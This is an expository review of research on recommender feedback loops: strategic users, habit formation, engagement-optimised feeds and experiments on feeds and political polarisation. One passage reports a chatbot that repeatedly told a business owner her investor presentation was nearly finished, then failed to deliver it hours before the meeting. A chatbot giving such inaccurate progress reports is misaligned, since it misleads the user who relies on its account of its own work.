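*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of 100 American TikTok users, about 60% of whom tried to curate their feeds. The paper then presents a model in which a new user starts with a trial period. The system shows a variety of content, records what the user watches, and uses that record to choose later recommendations. Users know this, so they weigh their enjoyment now against the recommendations they will get later.

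Suppose a folk music fan also enjoys chart pop. Playing a pop song during the trial gives the fan 1 unit of enjoyment, but raises the chance that the system will classify them as a mainstream listener from 10% to 40%. If a wrong classification would reduce later enjoyment by 5 units, the expected loss from playing the song is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units, so the fan should skip it. If the reduction would be only 2 units, the expected loss is 0.6 units and the fan should play it.

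Haupt and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If users care enough about future recommendations, and the system serves more than one type of content, some users will do better by not following their real tastes. In the researchers' main example, users with minority tastes skip mainstream content they would enjoy and consume all the niche content, including items they dislike. Consuming the disliked items does not follow from the example's own rules, because the system already classifies anyone who skips all mainstream content as a minority user. But skipping mainstream content is enough to make the group look more stereotypical than it is, even though the model assumes that the platform and its users have the same goals.

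The platform errs because it assumes that users' behaviour reflects their tastes. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes the common assumption that a person's reaction depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it. In the earlier example of a feed with two types of item, dividing clicks by appearances recovered the user's tastes, but this works only if the clicks are sincere. Someone who would enjoy 80% of pop songs but plays only 20%, for fear that the system will recommend too many, has a measured rate of 20%. If the system stopped learning from plays, the rate could rise to 80% with no change in taste.

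The same problem can affect a company's tests. A new algorithm may receive more likes because its recommendations are better, or because they are worse and users are working harder to correct them.

### How far steering goes

Cen and colleagues did not test whether steering improved anyone's recommendations, and they gave participants information about the algorithm that users of real platforms rarely get. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that strategic behaviour would be limited, partly because users have little ability to work out how a complex system will respond. The experiment by Cen and colleagues suggests that attempts to steer are common, but people may still misjudge what their actions achieve. One TikTok user surveyed by Haupt and colleagues described repeatedly clicking on and searching for a topic to see more of it, without knowing whether this worked.

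Steering is also difficult when people spend longest on things they value least. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to open an item but stays for as long as impulse dictates. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for 20 minutes and a more rewarding one for five. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will recommend the tempting video unless the user opens it less than a quarter as often as the other. The user must therefore refuse the tempting video more than three times in four, and give up whatever enjoyment it offers each time.

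Shirali proved that this is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead. Users who do not plan that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's goal. The required planning horizon can be long, but a way to signal disinterest with a little extra effort, such as another click, shortens it considerably. A later section discusses whether the control buttons on real platforms help.

Some users also have much less influence than others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a recommender that compresses everyone's ratings into a limited number of dimensions, as matrix factorisation does. If most of the information comes from the majority, the compression can discard the minority's tastes. Majority users get their favourite items, while minority users get popular items they do not like, even though they rated everything honestly. The paper examines when minority users can correct this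 by acting together. Users still drive the loop in such a system, but mainly as a group, so one person's recommendations may reflect other people's preferences.

### What chatbot users report

Chatbot users can steer more directly, by saying what they want. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Most of them mainly used ChatGPT. Participants recorded short videos about three notable experiences with AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Twelve interviews included an extra hour with a friend or relative, and twelve participants gave follow-up interviews.

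Participants most often said that regular use had increased their agency, meaning their ability to shape their own lives. They described completing tasks, thinking more clearly, managing emotions, and dealing with other people and institutions. One parent in Singapore had learned enough about autism services to question whether clinicians had the expertise they claimed.

Serious errors often did not stop people from using chatbots. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly reported that an investor presentation was nearly finished, then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. She made it herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. Another participant switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck. Their behavior looks more like pursuing their own goals than being led by a system.

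People with unstable lives or little support tended to report the largest gains in agency and to use chatbots for more sensitive matters. A few confident people with stable lives reported no gain. Some people with little confidence deferred to the chatbot, including a woman who kept revising work emails because she assumed its version was better than hers.

Interviews like these are good evidence of why people think they keep using chatbots, but they cannot show whether the gains are real or whether chatbots caused them. One woman credited AI with reversing her prediabetes, but there is no way to know from her account what would have happened without it. The study also recruited people who were already daily users, so it missed anyone who had stopped using chatbots because of errors, and it may therefore understate how much errors matter. Several of the researchers work at Google, which funded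 the study and sells a chatbot.

Participants had doubts too. One man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was losing his mental agility. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that people may feel more capable in the short term while losing skills they will need later.

### Where demand comes from

Even if a system follows demand closely, earlier exposure may have created that demand. The counterfactual-bot method treats a person's first 60 videos as evidence of their own taste, but the person may have found some of them through recommendations. If YouTube had turned a casual viewer into a committed one in 2018, a recording from 2022 would show only the commitment. Chen and colleagues raise the same possibility about their heavy viewers. The 2018 survey shows that hostile attitudes came before the viewing in 2020, but not that they came before any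 exposure to such videos.

The problem is greater for chatbots that remember their users. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a user's 500th interaction is with a different chatbot from their tenth, because the user's behaviour has helped to shape it. But the chatbot's earlier replies may also have influenced what the user now asks for.

Studies that use bots cannot establish whether users drive the loop, because a bot's preferences don't change with what it watches. Stray and colleagues note that bots may be more rigid than people, and that treating people as mechanical clickers can greatly overstate how much extreme content they would be shown. That would favour the demand view. However, a real person might come to like a suggested video and look for more, an effect that a bot with a fixed rule would miss. Experiments on real people's feeds test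 for this effect more directly, and some have found no change in opinions.

A second experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues imitated a viewer who becomes more moderate. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's history. After about 30 moderate videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of a moderate viewer. Their homepage recommendations also became neutral on average, but still included a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. The homepage took longer to adjust when the bots had started with 120 far-right videos instead of 30. A person who starts watching different videos can therefore change most of their recommendations fairly quickly but, unlike a bot, may still be tempted by the old ones that remain.

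## The view that repeated use builds habits people do not endorse

The third view concerns how much people use a system and how little thought they give to using it, while the first two concern what people watch, believe and want. Someone's politics and taste in music can stay the same for ten years while the number of times they unlock their phone each day triples. On this view, that increase is the loop's main effect, and research on opinions does not detect it.

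The case for this view starts with companies training their systems on engagement. Such systems get better at increasing visits and time spent, whether or not they change anyone's opinions. The live tests at LinkedIn and Chai both produced gains of this kind. A person who opens an app 40 times a day for two minutes spends almost 490 hours a year on it. Even if many of those visits are automatic, the platform records them as interest and trains the next version of the system on those records.

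### How a habit forms

*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) presents, as the emerging consensus, a theory in which a habit begins with a cue, a response and a reward. On a phone, the cue might be a lull in conversation, the response opening an app, and the reward a message from a friend. With repetition in a stable setting, memory gradually links the cue directly to the response, so that the cue brings the response to mind without any thought of the reward. People can still override a habit if they notice it and care enough. In the paper's opening example, a professor walks to a door he knows is closed for renovation, realises his mistake and goes to another door.

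A habit does not require an identical setting each time. According to *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023), a habit learned with one coffee cup can carry over to other cups that share its important features. A phone may provide an unusually stable cue, because it goes wherever its owner goes and its lock screen looks the same on a train as in bed.

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, measured how quickly a behaviour becomes automatic. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a healthy behaviour, such as eating fruit with lunch, and do it once a day after the same cue for 84 days. Participants rated how automatic it felt, which gave a score from 0 to 42. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

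automaticity on day x = a − b × exp(−cx).

Here a is the level at which the score flattens out, b is the distance from the starting score to that level, and c sets the speed. With the median values of a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042, the score starts at 5 and reaches about 15 after ten days and 26 after thirty. Between days 50 and 60 it rises by only a little over one point.

The median time to reach 95% of the final level was 66 days, but individual times ranged from 18 to 254. These figures come from the 39 people whose scores fitted the curve well, out of 82 who provided enough data. Missing a single day lowered the score by only 0.29 points and had no lasting effect. *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life* reports that later tracking studies found the same levelling off and similarly large differences between people, though much less was known about how habits fade.

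The 66-day figure is a poor guide to how quickly people form a habit of checking their phones. The volunteers wanted their new habits and practised them once a day, while few people set out to acquire a phone-checking habit, and they may repeat it dozens of times a day. The shape of the curve is more informative and suggests that a habit strengthens quickly at first and then approaches a ceiling, unlike the tastes in Jiang and colleagues' model, which could grow without limit.

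### When the reward has gone

A habit links a cue to a response, so it does not weaken immediately when the reward gets worse. Wood and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which rats that had long practiced pressing a lever for food kept pressing it when they no longer valued the food.

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tested the same idea on people. They gave 98 visitors to a campus cinema popcorn that was either an hour or a week old, then showed them 15 minutes of trailers. People liked the stale popcorn less, including those with strong popcorn habits, rating it 2.6 out of 7 on average compared with 3.5 for the fresh. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate 30 percentage points less of the box when it was stale, while habitual eaters ate about 63% either way.

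The habit depended on its usual setting. In a meeting room where people watched music videos, habitual eaters ate 23 percentage points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. In a second experiment, back in the cinema, habitual eaters also ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh when they used their non-dominant hand.

The cinema result is uncertain. The estimated difference for habitual eaters was about 10 points, but the margin of error ran from no difference to more than 20 points. The experiment also tested the habit against only one bad box of popcorn, whereas a feed that stayed dull for six months might well lose its habitual users.

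### Wanting without liking

Habit can explain why someone opens an app without thinking, but it is less good at explaining why someone deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Monday, which takes several deliberate steps. The distinction between wanting and liking, which comes from research on rats, offers an explanation.

In the 1980s, most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of a reward. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that challenged this view. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key brain areas never ate voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips normally when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued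 food more but showed no more signs of enjoying it. Dopamine therefore seemed to make rats want rewards rather than like them.

In 1993, Robinson and Berridge applied the distinction between wanting and liking to addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems lastingly over-reactive to reminders of the drug, so that they want it more without liking it more. Their liking need not fall. In a ten-year study that Robinson and Berridge cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more while their liking for it stayed high. Robinson and Berridge also distinguish wanting from habit, because people with addictions often find ingenious new ways to get drugs, which a fixed routine could not produce.

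Robinson and Berridge devised the theory to explain drug addiction, but they now think some people become similarly sensitised to gambling, food or sex. They also report that rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that is always followed by a reward. A feed in which only some posts are worth seeing resembles the uncertain cue, but this is only an analogy.

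Direct evidence on social media is mixed. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2022) asked 411 young adults to press keys that made app logos appear to move closer or further away. Participants were generally quicker to "approach" social media logos than those of apps such as Maps and Weather. Those with the strongest tendency checked social media more often but did not report more problematic use. Frequent checking could also have caused this tendency. For chatbots, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured wanting and liking separately in a four-week trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and described in a later section.

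### Two selves, one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models each user as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, while the reflective self weighs up the whole visit. The platform can observe only how long the user stays. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest has eaten nearly all of it. The refill may have pleased the guest, or the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

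A much simplified version of their model shows the problem. Suppose the user continues after each item with probability p, whatever the reflective self would prefer. The average session is then 1/(1 − p) items long, so raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it from 5 items to 10. If each item is worth 2 to the reflective self but takes time worth 3, the loss per session also doubles, from 5 to 10, while the platform sees a large improvement in engagement.

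A reflective self that foresaw this loss would never open the app, so in the simplified case something else, such as a habit, must open it. In the full model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, and it benefits from the first part of the session. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive self still continues after each one with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". If an item is worth v while interest lasts and always costs W in time, the averages are:

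value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the reflective self wants five items from the session, worth 5 in total. Increasing moreishness only adds items that the reflective self does not want.

| Moreishness, p | Items per visit | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
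| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Better content could also have doubled the session length. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions again grow from 5 items to 10, but their value rises from 5 to 10 instead of falling to zero. Session length alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero value. If moreishness rises any further, the user quits "cold turkey", even though every engagement figure had been improving until then.

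Moreishness and quality can also rise together. Suppose v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, where a visit lasts 6 items and is worth 6. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.9, where a visit lasts nearly 14 items and is worth nothing to the user.

The platform in the model aims to make its users happy and errs only by treating what they do as evidence of what they want, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. The model leaves out any effect of past use on how much people later want to use the platform. It also assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth, so they waste time at the end of visits but never start one that they expect to leave them worse off. Use can be harmful overall only if users misjudge its value or open the app out of habit before considering whether to.

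### What the view predicts

On the third view, people will keep using a system after their enjoyment has faded, regret some of that use, and seek limits on themselves, even limits with drawbacks. If a feed had instead changed someone's tastes, that person would enjoy what they now watch and have little reason to regret it. If users drove the loop, they would leave when they got bored and have no reason to lock themselves out. People already seek limits on other behavior. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) note that dieters and smokers ask friends to keep them on track, and that some people choose to face a penalty if they miss a goal.

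Habit theory also predicts that habits depend on their setting. Studies of people who moved house found that old habits weakened once the familiar cues were gone. Moving an app off the home screen should likewise reduce use, even if the owner's opinion of the app stays the same.

It is hard to establish that people keep using a service after they stop enjoying it, because they may be getting something else from it, such as relief from boredom or reassurance that they haven't missed a message. Some psychologists hold that all behaviour, including habit, serves a goal. Wood and colleagues object that nobody can test this claim, since its defenders can always propose another goal when researchers rule one out. But researchers can test whether a particular goal, such as relief from boredom, explains the behaviour if they specify that goal in advance.

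### Habits people are glad to have

Critics reply that automatic use is not evidence of harm unless people also object to it, because much valued behaviour is habitual. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits*, report that diary studies found people repeat much of their everyday behaviour out of habit. Wood (2023), in *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, describes habits as an important way in which people achieve long-term goals. A driver who puts on a seatbelt without thinking is safer for it, and someone who automatically opens a language app every morning may be happy with the habit.

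The think tank ITIF (2026) raised a related objection in November, after the European Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act. It argued that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use could make books and television addictive too, and that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. *Addictive online design* (2026), which the Commission's Joint Research Centre had published the day before, treats such design as a real problem but acknowledges gaps in the evidence and points of debate. ITIF's objection is stronger against the word "addictive" than against the third view, which requires only that people use a system more than they would choose to. A novel can also keep someone up late, but unlike a recommender system, it is not adjusted in response to keep them reading longer.

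Regret is also easy to report, and many people expect to hear statements like "I spend too long on my phone." People answer surveys after the evening's fun has ended, when they still have unfinished work. The preferences they state on reflection are not always right either. Kleinberg and colleagues assume these are the user's real preferences, but a person who plans to read Russian novels and watches comedies all week may have overestimated how much they like Russian novels.

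Someone who pays for a time limit, or keeps one on after an irritating first week, gives stronger evidence of wanting to cut down than someone who only complains. Experiments on phone and social media use have offered people such choices. These choices can still be ambiguous, because a person who switches a limit off may have given in to temptation or may have decided that the limit was a mistake.

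## Do recommendation feeds change opinions and choices, and do the changes last?

The first two views of the loop predict different results when a researcher alters somebody's feed. If systems change their users, a different feed should in time produce different opinions, whereas if users drive the loop, they will pick out what they already wanted and their opinions should stay much the same. Since 2020, researchers have run such experiments on tens of thousands of people, mostly with political content.

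These studies most often measure affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. Surveys often use a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 degrees and the other party 25 has a gap of 50.

### Taking the ranking away

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a set of experiments during the 2020 US election. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December. According to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023), it involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had agreed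 to take part.

Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one greatly changed what people saw and how much time they spent on the platform. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by the project's own researchers, reports that people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the US, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the switch cut their use by about a fifth. On Facebook, political content rose by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%. Yet after three months the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, polarisation on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

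Other experiments in the project also found no detectable change in political attitudes. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which left participants knowing less about the news. A second reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* describes another experiment, which cut exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% and found no detectable change even among people who had previously seen a lot of it.

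The project's leaders said they did not know why attitudes had not changed. Three months may be too short to change them, or people may get most of their political information elsewhere. Political content made up only 13.5% of the average participant's Facebook feed. Some participants also replaced the ranked feed they had lost with others. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also have ranked feeds.

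### What was the ranked feed in 2020?

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) questioned the comparison feed used by Guess and colleagues. They objected that the study had not reported 63 emergency "break-glass" changes that Meta made to Facebook's ranking around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. In a separate Meta dataset, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that began on 3 November and covered more than half of the experiment.

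That drop may explain part of the result from Guess and colleagues, who found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would have shown about 1.32 times as much untrustworthy content without them (1/0.76), or about 22% less than the chronological feed. The true figure is uncertain because the changes covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

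Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different ranking might produce different results. They stood by their overall conclusions. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures, but the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said the researchers had not discussed them widely (Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*).

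The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. A 70% cut in untrustworthy content did not detectably change participants' politics, so somewhat more of it in the comparison group probably would not have either. But the emergency changes may have calmed the ranked feed in other ways, and the public does not know when most of them took effect or what each one did.

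Chronological order is also an odd alternative to Facebook's ranking. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that Facebook's stock of posts suits a feed that ranks them. A feed sorted only by time includes every group's chatter and doesn't penalize people who post constantly. The experiment therefore compared Facebook's ranking with one rather poor substitute, and a better one might have had different effects.

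### Tilting the recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of a changing platform by building an imitation of YouTube and filling it with real videos. They ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. The first was about gun control and the others were about the minimum wage.

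In the first three experiments, each participant watched an opening video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. A random half of participants got three recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched. The rest got two from each side. People with clearly liberal or conservative views began with a video from their own side, while moderates began with one from either side at random. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

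Participants' choices shifted with the mix of videos recommended. With the tilted recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. Picking at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so these changes could have happened without any change in taste. Participants did favor their own side, though, picking its videos 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict under both kinds of recommendation.

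Opinions hardly changed. Liu and colleagues measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The tilt in recommendations had a significant effect on policy opinions in only two cases, both in the third experiment. Conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. Moderates' opinions did respond to which opening video they got, and some of the estimated effects were two or three times the smallest reliably detectable effect. The videos could evidently persuade people, but the mix of recommendations changed what they watched too little to affect their opinions much. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or grew more extreme, and this did not substantially shift opinions either.

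This is good evidence against the claim that a slanted sidebar radicalises large numbers of people in one sitting. Liu and colleagues do not extend that conclusion to months of viewing or to small, susceptible groups. If 2% of viewers had moved halfway along the scale and nobody else had moved, the average would have shifted by 0.01, too little for these experiments to detect reliably.

### Moving hostile posts

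Researchers can also rearrange a real feed without the platform's help, by having volunteers install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,256 US users of X in July and August 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers treated posts with at least four features as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of the average feed.

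The experiment lasted ten days, with normal feeds for the first three. In one part of the study, with 727 participants, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group. In the other part, with 529 participants, it added hostile posts to the treatment group's feeds.

| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party | Margin of error |
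|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 degrees | +0.2 to +4.1 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The margins of error are wide, so the true effects could be close to zero or twice as large as the estimates. Oddly, a small increase in hostile posts had about as much effect as removing nearly all of them, but given that uncertainty, this may be a coincidence. Participants probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

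The extra posts also increased the anger and sadness people reported when questioned within the feed, but the survey afterwards found no significant effect on emotions. The effect on warmth was still measurable the day after the experiment ended, but Piccardi and colleagues did not follow participants beyond that.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer experiment, with 9,386 people and six months of altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024. They tested five rankings. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning and moved down insults and outrage. Another added stories from credible news outlets. Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 49th percentile. On the thermometers, the gap between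 the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, as participants felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own.

Participants with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, particularly when the ranking added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds, which probably made the effects smaller.

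In both experiments, changing the content of a feed changed people's feelings about political opponents by a degree or two. The six-month experiment makes it less likely that such effects vanish as soon as people get used to the new feed. But it last surveyed people while the altered feeds were still running, so it does not show whether the effect would outlast them. Neither experiment tested whether the platforms' own rankings had made people more hostile.

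### Turning the algorithm on

Most people in these experiments had already used ranked feeds for years when the experiments began. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested switching people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In 2023, X users could choose between a "For you" feed, which ranks posts and adds some from accounts they do not follow, and a chronological "Following" feed. The researchers used the survey company YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one.

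The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. This created four groups, one for each combination of previous and assigned feed. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the main analysis groups all participants by assigned feed, whether or not they kept to it. At the end, participants answered questions about policy priorities and current events.

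| Opinion after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Chronological to ranked | Ranked to chronological | Stayed ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | 38% | 43% | 44% | 43% |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 22% | 23% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33% | 41% | 40% | 41% |

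People who switched to the ranked feed were 5 to 7 points more conservative on these questions than those who stayed on the chronological one. Their answers closely resembled those of people who had already been using the ranked feed. People who left the ranked feed did not become less conservative.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations to the right, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. That would take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Turning the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. This second estimate rests on three times as many people as the first, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the null result. If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, a mismatch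 this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The ranked feed changed what people thought about a prosecution and a war, but partisanship and affective polarisation (how people felt about the other party) did not change in either direction. The shift in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

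### Why switching off might do nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to accounts that people start following because of the ranked feed. For example, the ranked feed shows a user posts from a conservative activist, and the user follows that account. If the user later switches to the chronological feed, the activist's posts keep appearing because that feed shows posts from followed accounts.

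Several of their measurements fit this account. Some participants let a browser extension record the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones, while posts by political activists of either side made up 27.3% of the ranked feeds and 21.5% of the chronological ones. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. If these people had switched back, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological throughout. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

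The explanation could also reconcile the X results with the earlier ones from Facebook. When Guess and colleagues gave people a chronological feed in 2020, they kept the friends, pages and groups they had gathered during years of using a ranked one. So finding no effect from removing the ranking doesn't show that the ranking never had one. Gauthier and colleagues add that leaving a platform, which cuts people off from the accounts they follow, has had political effects. In a 2018 experiment, deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In 2020, deactivation also appeared to reduce reported votes for Trump, though that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

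The evidence for each step is weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that its effects persist comes from comparing two different groups of people. The data on followed accounts cover only 2,387 participants, of whom 556 had started on the chronological feed. Following and opinions also changed over the same seven weeks, and the experiment cannot show that one caused the other. Opinions may last even after the posts that prompted them stop, which would produce the same asymmetry even if people followed no new accounts.

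The asymmetry might also arise because different kinds of people used each feed. The ranked feed was the default in 2023, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news, and perhaps more responsive to new political material. Reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might still explain part of it.

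Apart from activist content, the feeds also differed in how much news they showed. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the ranked one, a much larger change than the increase in conservative posts. Seeing less news might therefore have shifted opinions by itself. But people who turned the algorithm off got much of that news back without changing their views, so the reduction in news is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless its effects also persist after the news returns.

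The results of the X and Facebook experiments differ mainly on opinions about issues. Affective polarisation did not change on either platform, even when people on X turned the algorithm on. Guess and colleagues measured opinions about issues three years earlier, on Facebook, and only in people who were losing the ranked feed.

### From 2023 to now

Gauthier and colleagues collected their data less than a year after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) and about a year before he endorsed Trump. They warn that the effects depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences. X may have changed its ranking since then, or during the experiment, without telling researchers. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook's ranking changed too, and came to show people less news.

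The same feed change on the same platform can have different effects at different times. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch from a ranked to a chronological feed, month by month. Engagement usually fell, as it did in the Facebook experiment, but it rose in about a third of the months. A seven-week experiment might have produced a different result if it had started in the spring.

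The 2023 results are therefore poor evidence of the direction in which X's feed shifts its users' opinions today. They are better evidence that a ranked feed can shift opinions within two months, and that removing it may not reverse the shift. Effects on other services probably depend on how people use them. On a video app whose users follow few accounts and watch whatever comes next, less of the algorithm's influence would remain after someone turned it off.

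### What a few thousand altered feeds leave out

The effects of long exposure are the hardest to study because almost nobody on a large platform is new to it. For someone who joined Facebook in 2010, the 2020 experiment could measure only the effect of three months of ranking, not of the ten years before. The models of drifting taste described earlier predict effects that build up over many rounds, so these experiments could miss them even if the models were right.

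Feeds may also affect people through other people. Suppose a ranking makes everyone four degrees colder towards the other party, one degree through their own feed and three through friends and relatives whose feeds have made them more hostile. An experiment that changes one feed in a thousand would remove only the degree that comes from a participant's own feed, which is a quarter of the total effect. Participants in the Facebook experiment who had chronological feeds still read posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because less polarised users tend to share less polarising material.

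Experiments on a few thousand volunteers also miss how creators would respond. A politician who loses some reach among those volunteers has no reason to post differently and probably will not notice. If every user's feed rewarded constructive posts, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more of them. Stray, Baker and colleagues think this could matter more than the spread of effects between users. However, some creators could learn to imitate whatever the new ranking favoured while remaining just as divisive.

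Only some of these omissions support the first view. Users who dislike a change can move to another app, as some of Guess and colleagues' participants did, and over several years many more might leave. Opinions also change for reasons unrelated to a feed, and a difference of a few points after seven weeks could fade during the next election campaign.

### Results that would change minds

A better test of persistence would start with people who are new to a platform. Researchers would randomly assign them to a ranked or chronological feed, switch everyone to the chronological feed after several months, and survey them again half a year later. A third group could start with a ranked feed that doesn't recommend accounts to follow, which would test the mechanism Gauthier and colleagues propose.

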